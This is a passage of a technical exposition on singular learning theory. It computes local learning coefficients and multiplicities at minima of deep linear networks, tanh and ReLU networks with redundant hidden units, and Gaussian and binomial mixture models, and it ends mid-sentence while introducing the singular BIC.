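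Shewchuk and Bhattacharya show in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* that a stratum that touches the closure of another lies entirely inside that closure. One stratum lies in the closure of another exactly when none of its ranks exceeds the corresponding rank of the other. By semicontinuity, lowering ranks while keeping the product equal to C therefore cannot make a minimum less degenerate.

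### From the pattern to the coefficient

A pattern is maximal if no rank in it can rise without another falling or the product's rank changing. The closures of the strata with maximal patterns are the irreducible components of W₀. To find λ at a minimum:

1. List the maximal patterns whose ranks are all at least as high as those at the minimum. These give the components that pass through it.
2. Compute the codimension of each component.
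3. Take half of the smallest codimension.

Hitchcock and Hoogland state this rule as a theorem for networks whose widths are all equal. They build on Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, who proved the corresponding result for the global coefficient and expected the local result to hold but did not prove it.

When all widths equal d, we can describe the components explicitly. Draw the threads in d straight rows, with breaks where one thread ends and another begins. The r full threads have no breaks, and each of the other d − r rows has at least one. If a row has two breaks, closing one of them raises some ranks but leaves the product's rank unchanged, so the pattern was not maximal. Each of these rows therefore has exactly one break on a maximal pattern. If e_k is the number of breaks at layer k, then

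e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L = d − r,

and every such choice of non-negative whole numbers gives one component. On it, layer k has rank at most d − e_k, and a run of consecutive layers has rank at most d minus the sum of its e_k.

The codimension comes from counting the directions in which small changes to the layers can move the product. Take r = 0 first. An input thread that stops at layer k can be joined to an output thread that starts just after layer j if j ≤ k, by changing any one layer from j to k. If j > k, there is a gap between the two threads, and no change to a single layer can close it. This gives the sum of e_j e_k over all pairs with j ≤ k. For general r, the full threads add r(2d − r) directions, so the codimension is

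r(2d − r) + ½[(d − r)² + e₁² + … + e_L²].

Because this number is also the rank of the Hessian, typical points of every component are Morse–Bott points.

For a fixed target, only the sum of squares differs between components. It is smallest when the layers share the lost dimensions as evenly as possible. The ranks at a particular minimum can rule out an even split. For example, if one layer is zero and all the others are invertible, the zero layer accounts for all the lost dimensions.

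### Three 2 × 2 layers

Let C = 0 and let all three layers be 2 × 2 matrices. The network has to lose two dimensions, and there are six ways to divide them among the layers:

- For (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), one layer is zero and the other two are arbitrary. The codimension is ½(4 + 4) = 4.
- For (1, 1, 0), A₁ and A₂ are singular, A₂A₁ = 0 and A₃ is arbitrary. The codimension is ½(4 + 2) = 3.
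- For (0, 1, 1), A₂ and A₃ are singular, A₃A₂ = 0 and A₁ is arbitrary. The codimension is again 3.
- For (1, 0, 1), A₁ and A₃ are singular and A₃A₂A₁ = 0. The codimension is again 3.

The rule therefore gives λ = 3/2 at any minimum on one of the last three components and λ = 2 at all other minima. Here we can check these values without the general theorem.

Suppose first that at least one layer is invertible. If it is A₁ or A₃, removing it changes the loss only by bounded factors. If it is A₂, we can use A₂A₁ as coordinates in place of A₁. Either way, this leaves a two-layer loss, for which we already know λ and m. λ is 2 if one of the remaining layers is zero and the other is invertible, and 3/2 otherwise. In both cases m = 1.

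Now suppose that no layer is invertible and that A₁ and A₃ have rank 1. Smooth changes of basis turn A₁ into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and x, and A₃ into one with entries 1 and z, where x and z vanish at the minimum. If B is the middle layer in the new bases, the loss is equivalent to

b₁₁² + x²b₁₂² + z²b₂₁² + x²z²b₂₂².

The first term contributes 1/2 to λ. Since B is singular and b₁₁ = 0 at the minimum, at least one of b₁₂ and b₂₁ is zero there.

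- If b₁₂ ≠ 0 and b₂₁ = 0, the second term behaves like x² and makes the last term irrelevant. The loss is then equivalent to b₁₁² + x² + z²b₂₁², so λ = 3/2 and m = 2. At such a point A₂A₁ = 0 but A₃A₂ ≠ 0. The mirror-image case has the same values.
- If both are zero, then A₂A₁ = 0 and A₃A₂ = 0. The terms x²b₁₂² and z²b₂₁² each have λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When losses in separate variables are added, the combined multiplicity is the sum of the multiplicities minus one. These two terms thus contribute 1 to λ and give m = 3. The last term is at most a constant times the second wherever |z| ≤ |b₁₂|. This region holds a fixed share of the low-loss volume, so the last term changes neither number, and again λ = 3/2.

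Similar calculations cover the points where A₁ or A₃ is zero. Altogether there are 27 rank patterns, compared with six for two layers:

| Minimum | Rank patterns | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer zero, the other two invertible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly one layer invertible | 12 | 3/2 | 1 |
| No layer invertible, exactly one of A₂A₁ and A₃A₂ zero | 4 | 3/2 | 2 |
| No layer invertible, A₂A₁ and A₃A₂ both zero | 8 | 3/2 | 3 |

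The third and fourth rows both include minima where every layer has rank 1. They differ only in the rank of a partial product, so the ranks of the individual layers alone do not determine m.

At every minimum with λ = 3/2, m equals the number of codimension-3 components that pass through the point. This equality does not hold in general. With four 2 × 2 layers, six codimension-3 components meet at the origin, but m is 5 there.

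### The most degenerate minima

Every partial product is a factor of C, so its rank is at least r. In the lowest possible pattern, every layer and every partial product has rank exactly r. The stratum with this pattern lies in the closure of every other stratum, so every component of W₀ passes through it and, by semicontinuity, its points are the most degenerate minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland state this for equal widths, but the argument also works for unequal widths.

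Aoyagi found the values at these points in 2024, for any widths:

1. Subtract r from each of the L + 1 widths and sort the results in increasing order.
2. Find the largest ℓ for which the ℓ + 1 smallest reduced widths add up to at least ℓ times the largest of them. Call these reduced widths δ₀, …, δ_ℓ and their sum s.
3. Round s/ℓ up to a whole number M, and set a = s − (M − 1)ℓ.

Then

**λ = ½r(d₀ + d_L − r) + [s² + a(ℓ − a)]/(4ℓ) − ¼(δ₀² + … + δ_ℓ²), and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.**

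For three 2 × 2 layers and C = 0, the four reduced widths are all 2. This gives ℓ = 3, s = 8, M = 3 and a = 2, so λ = (64 + 2)/12 − 4 = 3/2 and m = 3, as in the table. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi restate the multiplicity formula without the final +1, which would give m = 1 instead of 2 at the origin of the product loss (w₁w₂)².

If some layer has width r, then all of W₀ is Morse–Bott, so every minimum has λ = ½r(d₀ + d_L − r) and m = 1. At the other extreme, a hidden layer whose reduced width is above s/ℓ does not enter the formula, so widening it further adds parameters but changes neither λ nor m at the most degenerate minima.

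When C = 0, the formula also does not depend on the order of the widths. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call this surprising, because reordering can change the number of parameters and the number of components. A network with widths 2, 3, 2 has 12 weights, and W₀ has two components, both of codimension 4. With widths 2, 2, 3, the network has 10 weights, and W₀ has a third component, of codimension 6. The smallest λ is 2 in both networks. In the first network λ is 2 at every minimum, but in the second it is 3 where the first layer is invertible and the second layer is zero.

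When all layers have the same width, the smallest λ comes from dividing the d − r lost dimensions as evenly as possible among the layers. If a is now the remainder when d − r is divided by L, then m = a(L − a) + 1. So m = 1 whenever L divides d − r, as happens at the origin for two 2 × 2 layers.

The effect of depth is easier to see in a wide network. For C = 0 and layers of size 100 × 100:

| Layers | Smallest λ | m at the most degenerate minima | Largest λ |
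|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5000 | 1 | 5000 |
| 2 | 3750 | 1 | 5000 |
| 3 | 3333.5 | 3 | 5000 |
| 10 | 2750 | 1 | 5000 |
| 100 | 2525 | 1 | 5000 |
| 200 | 2525 | 10,001 | 5000 |

The largest λ occurs where one layer is zero and the rest are invertible, and it does not depend on depth. The smallest λ falls as more layers share the lost dimensions. With 100 layers, each layer loses one dimension, which is the most even split possible. Adding more layers increases m but leaves the smallest λ at d(d + 1)/4 = 2525, even though each new layer adds 10,000 parameters.

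### Why these networks are only mildly singular

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because the networks' global coefficient always equals half the codimension, its upper bound. The local theorem extends this result to every minimum when the layer widths are equal.

A mild singularity can still be very flat. At the origin of the three-layer example, the Hessian is zero and the loss has no terms below degree six, yet λ is no lower there than on the lowest-λ component through the origin. Components of a deep linear network thus cross like the two axes of (w₁w₂)², where only m changes at the crossing, rather than like the three lines of (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))², where λ falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

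In a deep linear network with equal widths, two minima with the same local codimension must have the same λ. This need not hold for nonlinear networks. In Graziani's one-unit network with a power activation, the two branches of W₀ have the same dimension, but λ is lower on the branch where the input weight is zero.

So even if counting dimensions gives the right λ for a linear network, it may not for a nonlinear one, where λ may be well below half the codimension. Hitchcock and Hoogland give the same warning about their tests of sampling methods, which use deep linear networks because the exact coefficients are known. Accurate estimates on these networks do not show that a method also works at minima where λ is below half the codimension.

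### When the list of components gets too long

To find λ at an arbitrary minimum, Hitchcock and Hoogland search for the maximal patterns with integer optimization. They maximize the sum of all the ranks, requiring that the ranks form a valid pattern and that each rank be at least as high as at the given minimum. The solution is one maximal pattern. They then add a constraint that excludes it and every pattern below it, and repeat until no solution remains.

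Each problem can take exponential time in the worst case, but they found that the number of components was the real obstacle. With equal widths, the number of components equals the number of ways to divide d − r lost dimensions among L layers, which is the binomial coefficient "d − r + L − 1 choose L − 1". For C = 0 this gives:

- 6 components for three layers of width 2
- 316,251 for five layers of width 50
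- about 4.3 trillion for ten layers of width 100

All of them pass through the origin, and fewer pass through minima of higher rank. For arbitrary minima, Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore used networks with at most five layers and about 10,000 parameters. For the most degenerate minima, Aoyagi's formula let them use networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

With equal widths, we don't need a full list, because only the smallest codimension matters. We can minimize e₁² + … + e_L² directly. The e_k must still add up to d − r, and their sum over the layers between level i and level j can be at most d − r_ij, where r_ij is the rank at the given minimum. Network-flow methods solve this kind of convex problem efficiently, even when the e_k must be whole numbers.

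Unequal widths are harder because the threads may not fit into straight rows. Koncki and Rimányi (2025) describe all the highest-dimensional components for any widths when C = 0 in *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*. Widths 2, 3, 2, 3 give three such components, each of codimension 4, and one consists of the parameters where A₃ and A₂A₁ both have rank at most 1. These components are enough to find the smallest λ. Finding λ at a minimum that lies on none of them also requires the lower-dimensional components, and Koncki and Rimányi call even counting all the components and finding their dimensions "an ambitious problem".

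## What are the values at dead, duplicated and zero-output hidden units?

Minima with the same local codimension can have different λ even in a tanh network with only two hidden units. Take the network

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

with one input, one output and no biases, and suppose the true function is a* tanh(b*x), where a* and b* are both nonzero. One hidden unit would be enough, so the other is spare. Its weights can leave the function unchanged in several ways, and λ depends on which.

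### Three families of minima

- **Zero output weight:** unit 1 has the true weights (a*, b*), a₂ is zero and b₂ is free.
- **Zero input weight:** unit 1 again has the true weights, b₂ is zero and a₂ is free, because tanh(0) = 0.
- **Duplication:** both input weights equal b*, and the output weights add up to a*.

Each family is a line in the four-dimensional parameter space, so its codimension is 3. Swapping the two units turns these lines into others, as does flipping the signs of both weights of one unit, because tanh is odd. There are twelve lines in all. A zero-output line crosses a zero-input line where both weights of the spare unit are zero, and it crosses duplication lines at b₂ = b* and b₂ = −b*.

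Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network can do without one of its hidden units only in these cases. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, worked out the shape of each family for networks with L inputs and biases. With one spare unit, the zero-output family has dimension L + 1, the zero-input family has dimension 2, and duplication still gives a line. They also recall that the Fisher information matrix is singular exactly at the parameters with a superfluous unit. Later papers use the terms *elimination singularities* where a unit has a zero weight and *overlap singularities* where two units coincide. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) survey the statistical consequences. One is that the maximum likelihood estimator no longer follows a Gaussian distribution, even with unlimited data.

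*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes all the parameters that compute a given function, for any number of spare units. If there is at least one spare unit, any two such parameters are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function doesn't change. Seven segments always suffice if at least half of the units are spare. Some pairs of parameters in the two-unit example need all seven, such as b₁ = b*, b₂ = 0 and b₁ = −b*, b₂ = 0 with a₂ nonzero at both. The path between these two passes through every kind of minimum in the example.

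### Five kinds of minimum

We assume the inputs vary over an interval, so different functions of x also differ on the data. K is then equivalent to the sum of the squared coefficients of the independent functions that make up f(x) − a* tanh(b*x).

Start with a spare unit that is not a copy. Small changes to the two weights of unit 1 add multiples of tanh(b*x) and of its derivative with respect to b*. This gives two squares, p² + q², which contribute 1 to λ. The spare unit adds a third term:

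- If a₂ = 0 and b₂ is neither 0 nor ±b*, the unit adds a₂ tanh(b₂x), so the third term is a₂².
- If b₂ = 0 and a₂ ≠ 0, it adds about a₂b₂x, and since a₂ is nearly constant the third term is b₂².
- If both weights are zero, it again adds about a₂b₂x, but now both factors vary, so the third term is a₂²b₂².

The first two cases are Morse–Bott points with λ = 3/2 and m = 1. In the third case the extra term is the product loss from the start of the report, so λ is still 3/2 but m = 2.

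For duplicated units, write b₁ = b* + u₁ and b₂ = b* + u₂, and let φ stand for tanh(bx) with derivatives φ′, φ″ with respect to b, all at b = b*. Then

f(x) − a* tanh(b*x) = (a₁ + a₂ − a*) φ + (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂) φ′ + ½(a₁u₁² + a₂u₂²) φ″ + …

Use the first two coefficients as coordinates p and q, together with a₂ and the gap v = u₂ − u₁. When p and q vanish, the coefficient of φ″ becomes a₁a₂v²/(2a*), and every later coefficient is a₁a₂v² times something small. K is therefore equivalent to

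p² + q² + a₁²a₂²v⁴.

If both output weights are nonzero, the last term behaves like v⁴ and adds only 1/4, so λ = 5/4. If a₂ = 0, the last term behaves like a₂²v⁴. This has the same form as the earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4 and m = 1 at the origin, so the total is again 5/4.

| Minimum | K is equivalent to | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ = 0, b₂ not 0 or ±b* | p² + q² + a₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
| b₂ = 0, a₂ ≠ 0 | p² + q² + b₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
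| a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 0 | p² + q² + a₂²b₂² | 3/2 | 2 |
| b₁ = b₂ = b*, both output weights nonzero | p² + q² + v⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| b₁ = b₂ = b*, a₂ = 0 | p² + q² + a₂²v⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |

All twelve lines have half-codimension 3/2, but λ reaches that value only where the units differ. The global coefficient is 5/4.

### Why a copy costs less

A spare unit near zero adds a multiple of x, which unit 1 cannot produce or cancel by changing its own weights slightly. A copy that moves away from b* adds a multiple of φ′, which unit 1 can cancel by moving slightly the other way, leaving only the second-order effect.

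For example, let a* = b* = 1 and give each copy an output weight of 1/2. Raising the input weight of one copy by 0.1 changes the output at x = 1 by about 0.019. If we also lower the other copy's input weight by 0.1, the change is only about −0.003. With steps of 0.01, the two changes are about 0.0021 and −0.00003, so the first shrinks by a factor of about ten and the second by about a hundred.

Duplicating a unit gives a lower λ than adding a zero-output unit only when there is one input. With N inputs, the true unit contributes (N + 1)/2 to λ, and a spare unit with zero output weight and its own incoming weights still adds 1/2. Two copies can separate in N directions, and K grows like the fourth power of the distance between them, so the copy adds N/4 if both output weights are nonzero. This is less than 1/2 for one input, equal to 1/2 for two, and greater for three or more. In the two-input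 exponential network that Luo and colleagues studied, λ is therefore 2 both on the line of duplicated units and at typical points of the planes.

For N inputs, the low-loss region around a copy with zero output weight also includes part of the zero-output family. The last term is a₂² times the fourth power of the distance, so the copy adds the smaller of 1/2 and N/4. These are equal when N = 2, so m rises to 2.

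### Several spare units

With more spare units λ can grow much more slowly than the number of units, since the effects of different units can cancel. Suppose three spare tanh units all have weights near zero, with output weights aᵢ and input weights bᵢ. Together they add

(Σ aᵢbᵢ) x − (Σ aᵢbᵢ³) x³/3 + (Σ aᵢbᵢ⁵) 2x⁵/15 − …

The coefficients are the product of the row of output weights and a matrix of powers of the input weights. This matrix resembles a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows have the form 1, b, b², …, so Aoyagi (2008) calls the singularities "Vandermonde matrix type" in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*. Normal mixtures have singularities of the same type, but with all powers instead of only the odd ones.

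We can bound λ here by finding a large region where the loss is below about ε. If the three input weights have size about ε^(1/6), they occupy a volume of about ε^(1/2). The coefficient of x³ is then at most about ε^(1/2) whatever the output weights are, so its square is at most about ε, and the later coefficients are smaller. Only the coefficient of x needs a further restriction. It contains one factor of ε^(1/6), so one combination of the output weights has to be below about ε^(1/3). The region's volume is therefore about ε^(1/2 + 1/3), and the spare units add at most 5/6 to λ. The true unit contributes 1, so λ ≤ 11/6. Three spare units with zero output weights and different generic input weights would instead add 3/2, giving λ = 5/2.

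Kurumadani carries out this trade-off by blow-ups for networks with any number of inputs, hidden units and outputs, in the 2026 work on upper bounds. The result reads like a shopping problem:

- The budget is the number of incoming weights of the spare units.
- The demand is the number of their output weights, and one never buys more items than that.
- Each item is an independent function that the spare units can add to an output. Its price is the power of the incoming weights in its coefficient.
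- Items with the same price stand on one shelf, and one buys from the cheapest shelf first. Fractions of items are allowed.

If r is the rank of the Fisher information matrix at the minimum, the bound is

2λ ≤ r + the number of items bought.

For the three spare units, r = 2 and the budget is 3. The function x uses 1 of this budget, and the remaining 2 covers two thirds of x³, which needs 3. This gives 2λ ≤ 2 + (1 + 2/3), or λ ≤ 11/6 as before.

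Kurumadani applies the rule at two minima. At P₁, all weights of the spare units are zero. The rule there uses the orders of the activation's nonzero derivatives at zero, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With N inputs and M outputs, each such order s has M terms for every monomial of degree s in the inputs.

At P₂, which Kurumadani treats for one input only, the spare units have zero output weights and copy the input weight of one true unit. With one output, the true unit can cancel the first-order effect, which leaves one effect at each order from 2 up. With M outputs, it can cancel only one of the M first-order effects, so M − 1 remain at first order and M at each higher order.

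The two-unit example has one spare unit, so the budget and the demand are both 1. At P₁ the budget covers one item, and 2λ = 3. At P₂ the item that needs the least budget needs 2, so the budget covers half of it, and 2λ = 5/2. Halving these gives the table's values of λ, 3/2 and 5/4.

### Copies or zeros?

The rule gives the following values for a tanh network with one input, one output and one true unit. The last column is for spare units with zero output weights and distinct generic input weights.

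| Spare units | λ at P₁ (all zero) | λ at P₂ (all copies) | λ with distinct input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11/6 | 5/3 | 5/2 |
| 9 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 11/2 |
| 16 | 3 | 19/6 | 9 |
| 100 | 6 | 7.36 | 51 |

P₂ has the smaller value with up to eight spare units, the two tie at nine, and P₁ has the smaller value from ten on. P₂ starts lower because the first item uses two spare units there, compared with one at P₁. Later items use fewer units at P₂ than at P₁, where the even powers are missing. When k is large, k spare units are enough for about √k items at P₁ and √(2k) at P₂. The same crossover holds for sin and arctan, which are also odd functions.

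The swish activation x/(1 + e^(−x)) has nonzero derivatives at zero of orders 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and every even order after that. Because the second order in this list is only 2, P₂ has a smaller bound than P₁ for up to 16 spare units, and the two tie at 17. The activation e^x − 1 has nonzero derivatives of every positive order at zero, so P₂ never has the larger bound.

The crossover changes with more outputs. For tanh-type activations and M ≥ 3 outputs, Kurumadani finds that the bound at P₂ is no larger than the bound at P₁ for up to M + 3 spare units. For two outputs, Kurumadani puts the limit at four spare units, but the rule gives equal bounds from five to eight, and the bound at P₁ becomes lower only at nine.

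With many inputs, zero weights no longer lower the bound much under this rule. Consider tanh units with ten inputs and one output. Ten items count as 1 each toward a limit, and another 220 count as 3 each. Each spare unit requires one more item and raises the limit by 10. All the required items fit within the limit for up to about 157,000 spare units, so the bound at P₁ is 1/2 per spare unit, though the true value could be lower.

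### When the bound is exact

The rule comes from a region where the spare units' incoming weights are nonzero and in general position. There, one can use the coefficients as coordinates in place of the output weights. If this substitution works at every nonzero choice of the incoming weights, Kurumadani's bound is exact, and m = 2 if the budget runs out exactly as a shelf is emptied and m = 1 otherwise. The condition holds for the single spare unit above, where the budget empties the first shelf at P₁ (m = 2) but covers only half an item at P₂ (m = 1).

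For three spare units at P₁, the condition fails where, for example, two of the input weights are equal, and the theorem alone then gives only an upper bound. But exact values are available for one input. Kurumadani notes that the bound at P₁ agrees with Aoyagi's earlier result when the degrees of the activation function's nonzero Taylor terms are evenly spaced, as they are for tanh. The smaller of the two tanh bounds also agrees with Aoyagi's global coefficient.

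With several inputs the bound can be strict, as at the origin of a two-layer linear network with equal widths. The rule considers only regions where all the incoming weights shrink at the same rate, but this network has more low-loss volume where the incoming weights vanish in about half of the hidden directions and the outgoing weights vanish in the other half.

Aoyagi's 2008 theorem also covers minima that mix these cases. Aoyagi groups the hidden units by their incoming weights, counting b and −b as equal for tanh. One group has zero incoming weights, each true unit forms a group with its copies, and any other units form further groups. Aoyagi proves that λ is the sum of the groups' coefficients, because expansions around different incoming weights produce independent functions.

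Take two true units and two spare ones, with one input and one output. The true units contribute 2, and the spare ones add:

- 1/2 if both copy the same true unit, or if each copies a different one
- 2/3 if both have zero weights
- 3/4 if one is a copy and the other has zero weights
- 1 if both have zero output weights and distinct generic input weights

With three spare units, the coefficient also depends on whether they all copy the same true unit. They add 2/3 at P₂, where all three copy the same one, but 3/4 if two copy one true unit and the third copies the other.

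Even within one group, λ can depend on the output weights. Suppose one true unit has three copies and all four output weights have the same sign. The coefficient of φ″ is then a weighted variance of the four input weights, which is zero only if the input weights are all equal. K grows like the fourth power of the distance in three directions, so λ = 1 + 3/4 = 7/4. At P₂, where the three spare output weights are zero, λ is 5/3. Parameters near P₂ include output weights of both signs, so the second-order effects of different copies can cancel even when the input weights differ.

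### Dead ReLU units

A ReLU unit computes a·max(0, bx + c). Practitioners call it dead if bx + c is negative for every input that can occur, so that it outputs zero. If the inputs are bounded, the output stays zero after any small change to a, b and c, which is not possible for a tanh unit. The loss therefore doesn't depend on these three weights near that point, and they add nothing to λ.

In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) compare smooth and ReLU networks. They add spare units to a trained network by copying a unit, making the new units inactive, or setting the new units' outgoing weights to zero. In ReLU networks, adding inactive units always turns a minimum of the smaller network into a minimum of the larger one, and at zero training loss it leaves more flat directions than in a smooth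 network. They connect this extra flatness to better generalization bounds.

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true function is one ReLU unit with its kink, the point where bx + c = 0, at x = 1/2. Only the slope ab and the position of the kink affect the function, so λ = 1 without a spare unit. A dead spare unit leaves λ at 1, but one with zero output weight and its own kink inside the input range adds 1/2, just as a tanh unit does.

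A unit with b = c = 0 also adds nothing to the local learning coefficient, whatever its output weight. A fixed share of small changes to b and c make the unit dead, and these changes alone provide enough low-loss volume to keep the coefficient from rising. A tanh unit with zero input weight and nonzero output weight adds 1/2.

In 2025 Aoyagi derived a general formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The method divides the inputs into regions according to which units are active. The network is linear within each region, so the results for reduced-rank regression apply, with one extra input for the bias. Units that output zero on all inputs throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum are removed first. In Aoyagi's example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative, so one of the two hidden units, max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1), is never active and can be deleted along with its weights. The remaining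 units fall into groups, presumably those that are active on the same inputs. Then λ is the sum of the groups' linear-network coefficients, and m is 1 plus the sum of the groups' values of m − 1.

This agrees with the values 1 and 3/2 in the example. But the lemmas in the proof assume analytic functions, and the boundaries between regions move when the weights change. For example, suppose a ReLU unit and its copy both have kinks at 1/2 and nonzero output weights, and we move the kinks a distance v apart while keeping the function correct to the right of both. The error is then nonzero only on an interval whose length is proportional to v, and its size there is also proportional to v. The squared error is therefore proportional to |v|³, so the copy adds 1/3 to λ, which makes λ = 4/3. If the two units count as one group, the linear formula gives 1, because it leaves out the interval between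 the kinks.

The volume law fails for some ReLU losses. If the true function is zero and every hidden unit is dead, K is zero on an open set. The low-loss volume then tends to a positive constant, which would mean λ = 0, but the law requires λ > 0.

Unbounded inputs cause a different problem. Suppose x has a standard normal distribution and a spare unit has a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1. The unit is off for every input, but a small nonzero b activates it for very large inputs of one sign. These inputs are so rare that the loss is roughly e^(−1/(2b²)). It stays below 10⁻⁸ for |b| up to about 0.22, and below 10⁻¹⁶ for |b| up to about 0.14. The range of b that keeps the loss below ε shrinks like 1/√(log(1/ε)), more slowly than any power of ε. The volume law requires m to be a positive integer, which rules out a negative power of the logarithm, so no multiplicity describes this minimum.

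## Do mixture models show the same variation?

A mixture model describes data from several groups when each observation's group was not recorded. In a simple Gaussian case, each observation has probability a of coming from a normal distribution with mean b₁ and probability 1 − a of coming from one with mean b₂, where both distributions have variance 1. If the data come from a single normal distribution with mean 0, the model needs only one component, and λ depends on how the parameters remove the other.

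### Two Gaussians where one would do

The model matches the truth on three lines in its three-dimensional parameter space:

- a = 0 and b₂ = 0, with b₁ free. The first component is empty.
- a = 1 and b₁ = 0, with b₂ free. The second component is empty.
- b₁ = b₂ = 0, with a free. The two components have merged.

The merged line runs from a = 0 to a = 1 and meets one of the other lines at each end. All three lines have codimension 2, so half the codimension is 1 everywhere.

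To find λ we can compare moments. Let m_k = ab₁^k + (1 − a)b₂^k, the weighted average of the k-th powers of the two means. The ratio of the model's density to the true density is a sum of orthogonal polynomials in x with coefficients proportional to m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, so K is equivalent to a weighted sum of the squares of these moments. From the third moment on,

m_k = (b₁ + b₂)m_(k−1) − b₁b₂m_(k−2),

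so the first two moments determine the rest, and K is equivalent to m₁² + m₂². K is not an analytic function of the parameters for this model, but Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, point out that Watanabe's theory still applies, because analytic functions bound the log-likelihood ratios closely enough.

Near a minimum with a < 1, we can replace the coordinate b₂ with p = m₁. When p = 0, b₂ = −ab₁/(1 − a) and m₂ = ab₁²/(1 − a), so K is equivalent to p² + a²b₁⁴.

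| Minimum | K is equivalent to | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component empty, b₁ ≠ 0 | p² + a² | 1 | 1 |
| Merged, 0 < a < 1 | p² + b₁⁴ | 3/4 | 1 |
| Corner: a = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 0 | p² + a²b₁⁴ | 3/4 | 1 |

The points with a = 0 lie on the edge of the parameter region, but here the edge only removes the half with a < 0, which changes neither exponent.

Merging two mixture components is like duplicating a hidden unit, and λ is lower at the minima where components merge for the same reason. If both means move from 0 to 0.2, K is 0.02. If the components have equal weight and their means move to 0.2 and −0.2 instead, the overall mean stays at 0 and the variance rises only from 1 to 1.04, so K is about 0.0004.

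Drton and Plummer tested the global value, 3/4, by simulation. For sample sizes n from 50 to 100, they repeatedly drew data from a standard normal distribution and computed the marginal likelihood, which is the average of the likelihood over the prior. Twice the log of its ratio to the likelihood under the true distribution should be roughly linear in log n, with slope −2λ. The fitted slope was −1.62, against −1.5 in theory. The slope would be −2 if the empty points determined the global value. They also drew data from a mixture with means −2 and 2. There the model is regular apart from the swap of the two components, so λ = 3/2, and the fitted slope was −2.98, against −3 in theory.

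### Coins tossed t times

The same calculation works for binomial mixtures, such as the earlier example with two coins and two tosses. There are now t tosses, and the two coins are picked with probabilities a and 1 − a. The data come from a single coin whose probability of heads is strictly between 0 and 1, and b₁ and b₂ are now the differences between the two coins' probabilities of heads and the true one. For any coin, the probability of each number of heads is a polynomial of degree t in the coin's probability of heads, so the data determine only m₁, …, m_t.

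With two or more tosses, K is again equivalent to m₁² + m₂². W₀ consists of the same three lines, cut off where a probability reaches 0 or 1. λ is again 1 at the empty points and 3/4 at the merged points. It is also 3/4 at the corner, a case Kurumadani's formula did not cover.

The distribution of a single toss depends only on the overall probability of heads, so K is equivalent to m₁². W₀ is now the whole surface ab₁ + (1 − a)b₂ = 0. For example, if the true coin is fair, the surface includes an equal mixture of a 40% coin and a 60% coin. The derivatives of m₁ with respect to b₁ and b₂ are a and 1 − a, which cannot both be zero, so every minimum is a Morse–Bott point with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The difference between empty and merged components appears only when the data can reveal the spread between the two coins.

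Yamazaki and Watanabe had published a matching value in 2004. As Drton and Plummer report it, a binomial mixture of i components has global coefficient i − 5/4 when the true distribution has i − 1 components, which gives 3/4 for i = 2. The i − 1 true components have 2i − 3 free parameters, which contribute i − 3/2, and the spare component adds 1/4 by merging with a true one. Leaving it empty would add 1/2 instead, for a total of i − 1.

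### More than one spare component

Larger mixtures are simpler than networks because mixture weights cannot be negative. Suppose k Gaussians of variance 1 model a single true Gaussian at 0. If the means stay in a bounded region, every moment from the third on is at most a constant times the second moment, m₂, because m₂ is a sum of non-negative terms, which cannot cancel. So K is equivalent to m₁² + m₂² for any k. m₂ is small only if each component is nearly empty or has its mean near 0. The true component contributes 1/2 to λ, and each spare component adds 1/4 if it has merged with the true one, or 1/2 if it is empty and its mean is away from 0.

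*Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) surveys exact values for normal mixtures and other models. Aoyagi notes that several earlier papers, including work by Yamazaki and Watanabe, had given only upper bounds. For a single true Gaussian, Aoyagi's formula starts to differ from the count above at four components.

| Components | All spare ones empty | All merged, weights ≥ 0 | Aoyagi's formula for all merged |
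|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5/4 | 7/6 |
| 5 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 4/3 |
| 6 | 3 | 7/4 | 3/2 |

The last two columns differ because Aoyagi's theorem allows small negative weights, so the second-order effects of spare components can cancel, as they can for copies of a tanh unit. In an actual mixture these effects cannot cancel, so the value for four components should be 5/4.

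For binomial mixtures with i components and j true ones, Drton and Plummer give the upper bound (i + 3j)/4 − 1/2, which they do not expect to be exact in general. With one true component, the bound equals (i + 1)/4, the value in the third column. It is exact in that case if each coin is tossed at least twice, by the argument about non-negative weights.

### Choosing the number of components

These coefficients matter in practice because people often choose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty is (log n)/2 per parameter. Going from one unit-variance Gaussian to two adds two parameters, so with 1,000 observations BIC's penalty divides the larger model's estimated marginal likelihood by an extra factor of 1,000. If one Gaussian is enough, the larger model's true marginal likelihood is smaller than the one-Gaussian model's by a factor of only about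 n^(3/4 − 1/2), or 5.6, up to a constant. BIC therefore tends to select too few components.

One cannot simply replace the parameter count by λ, since λ depends on the true number of components, which is the unknown. Drton and Plummer's way out is a criterion they call sBIC, for singular BIC:

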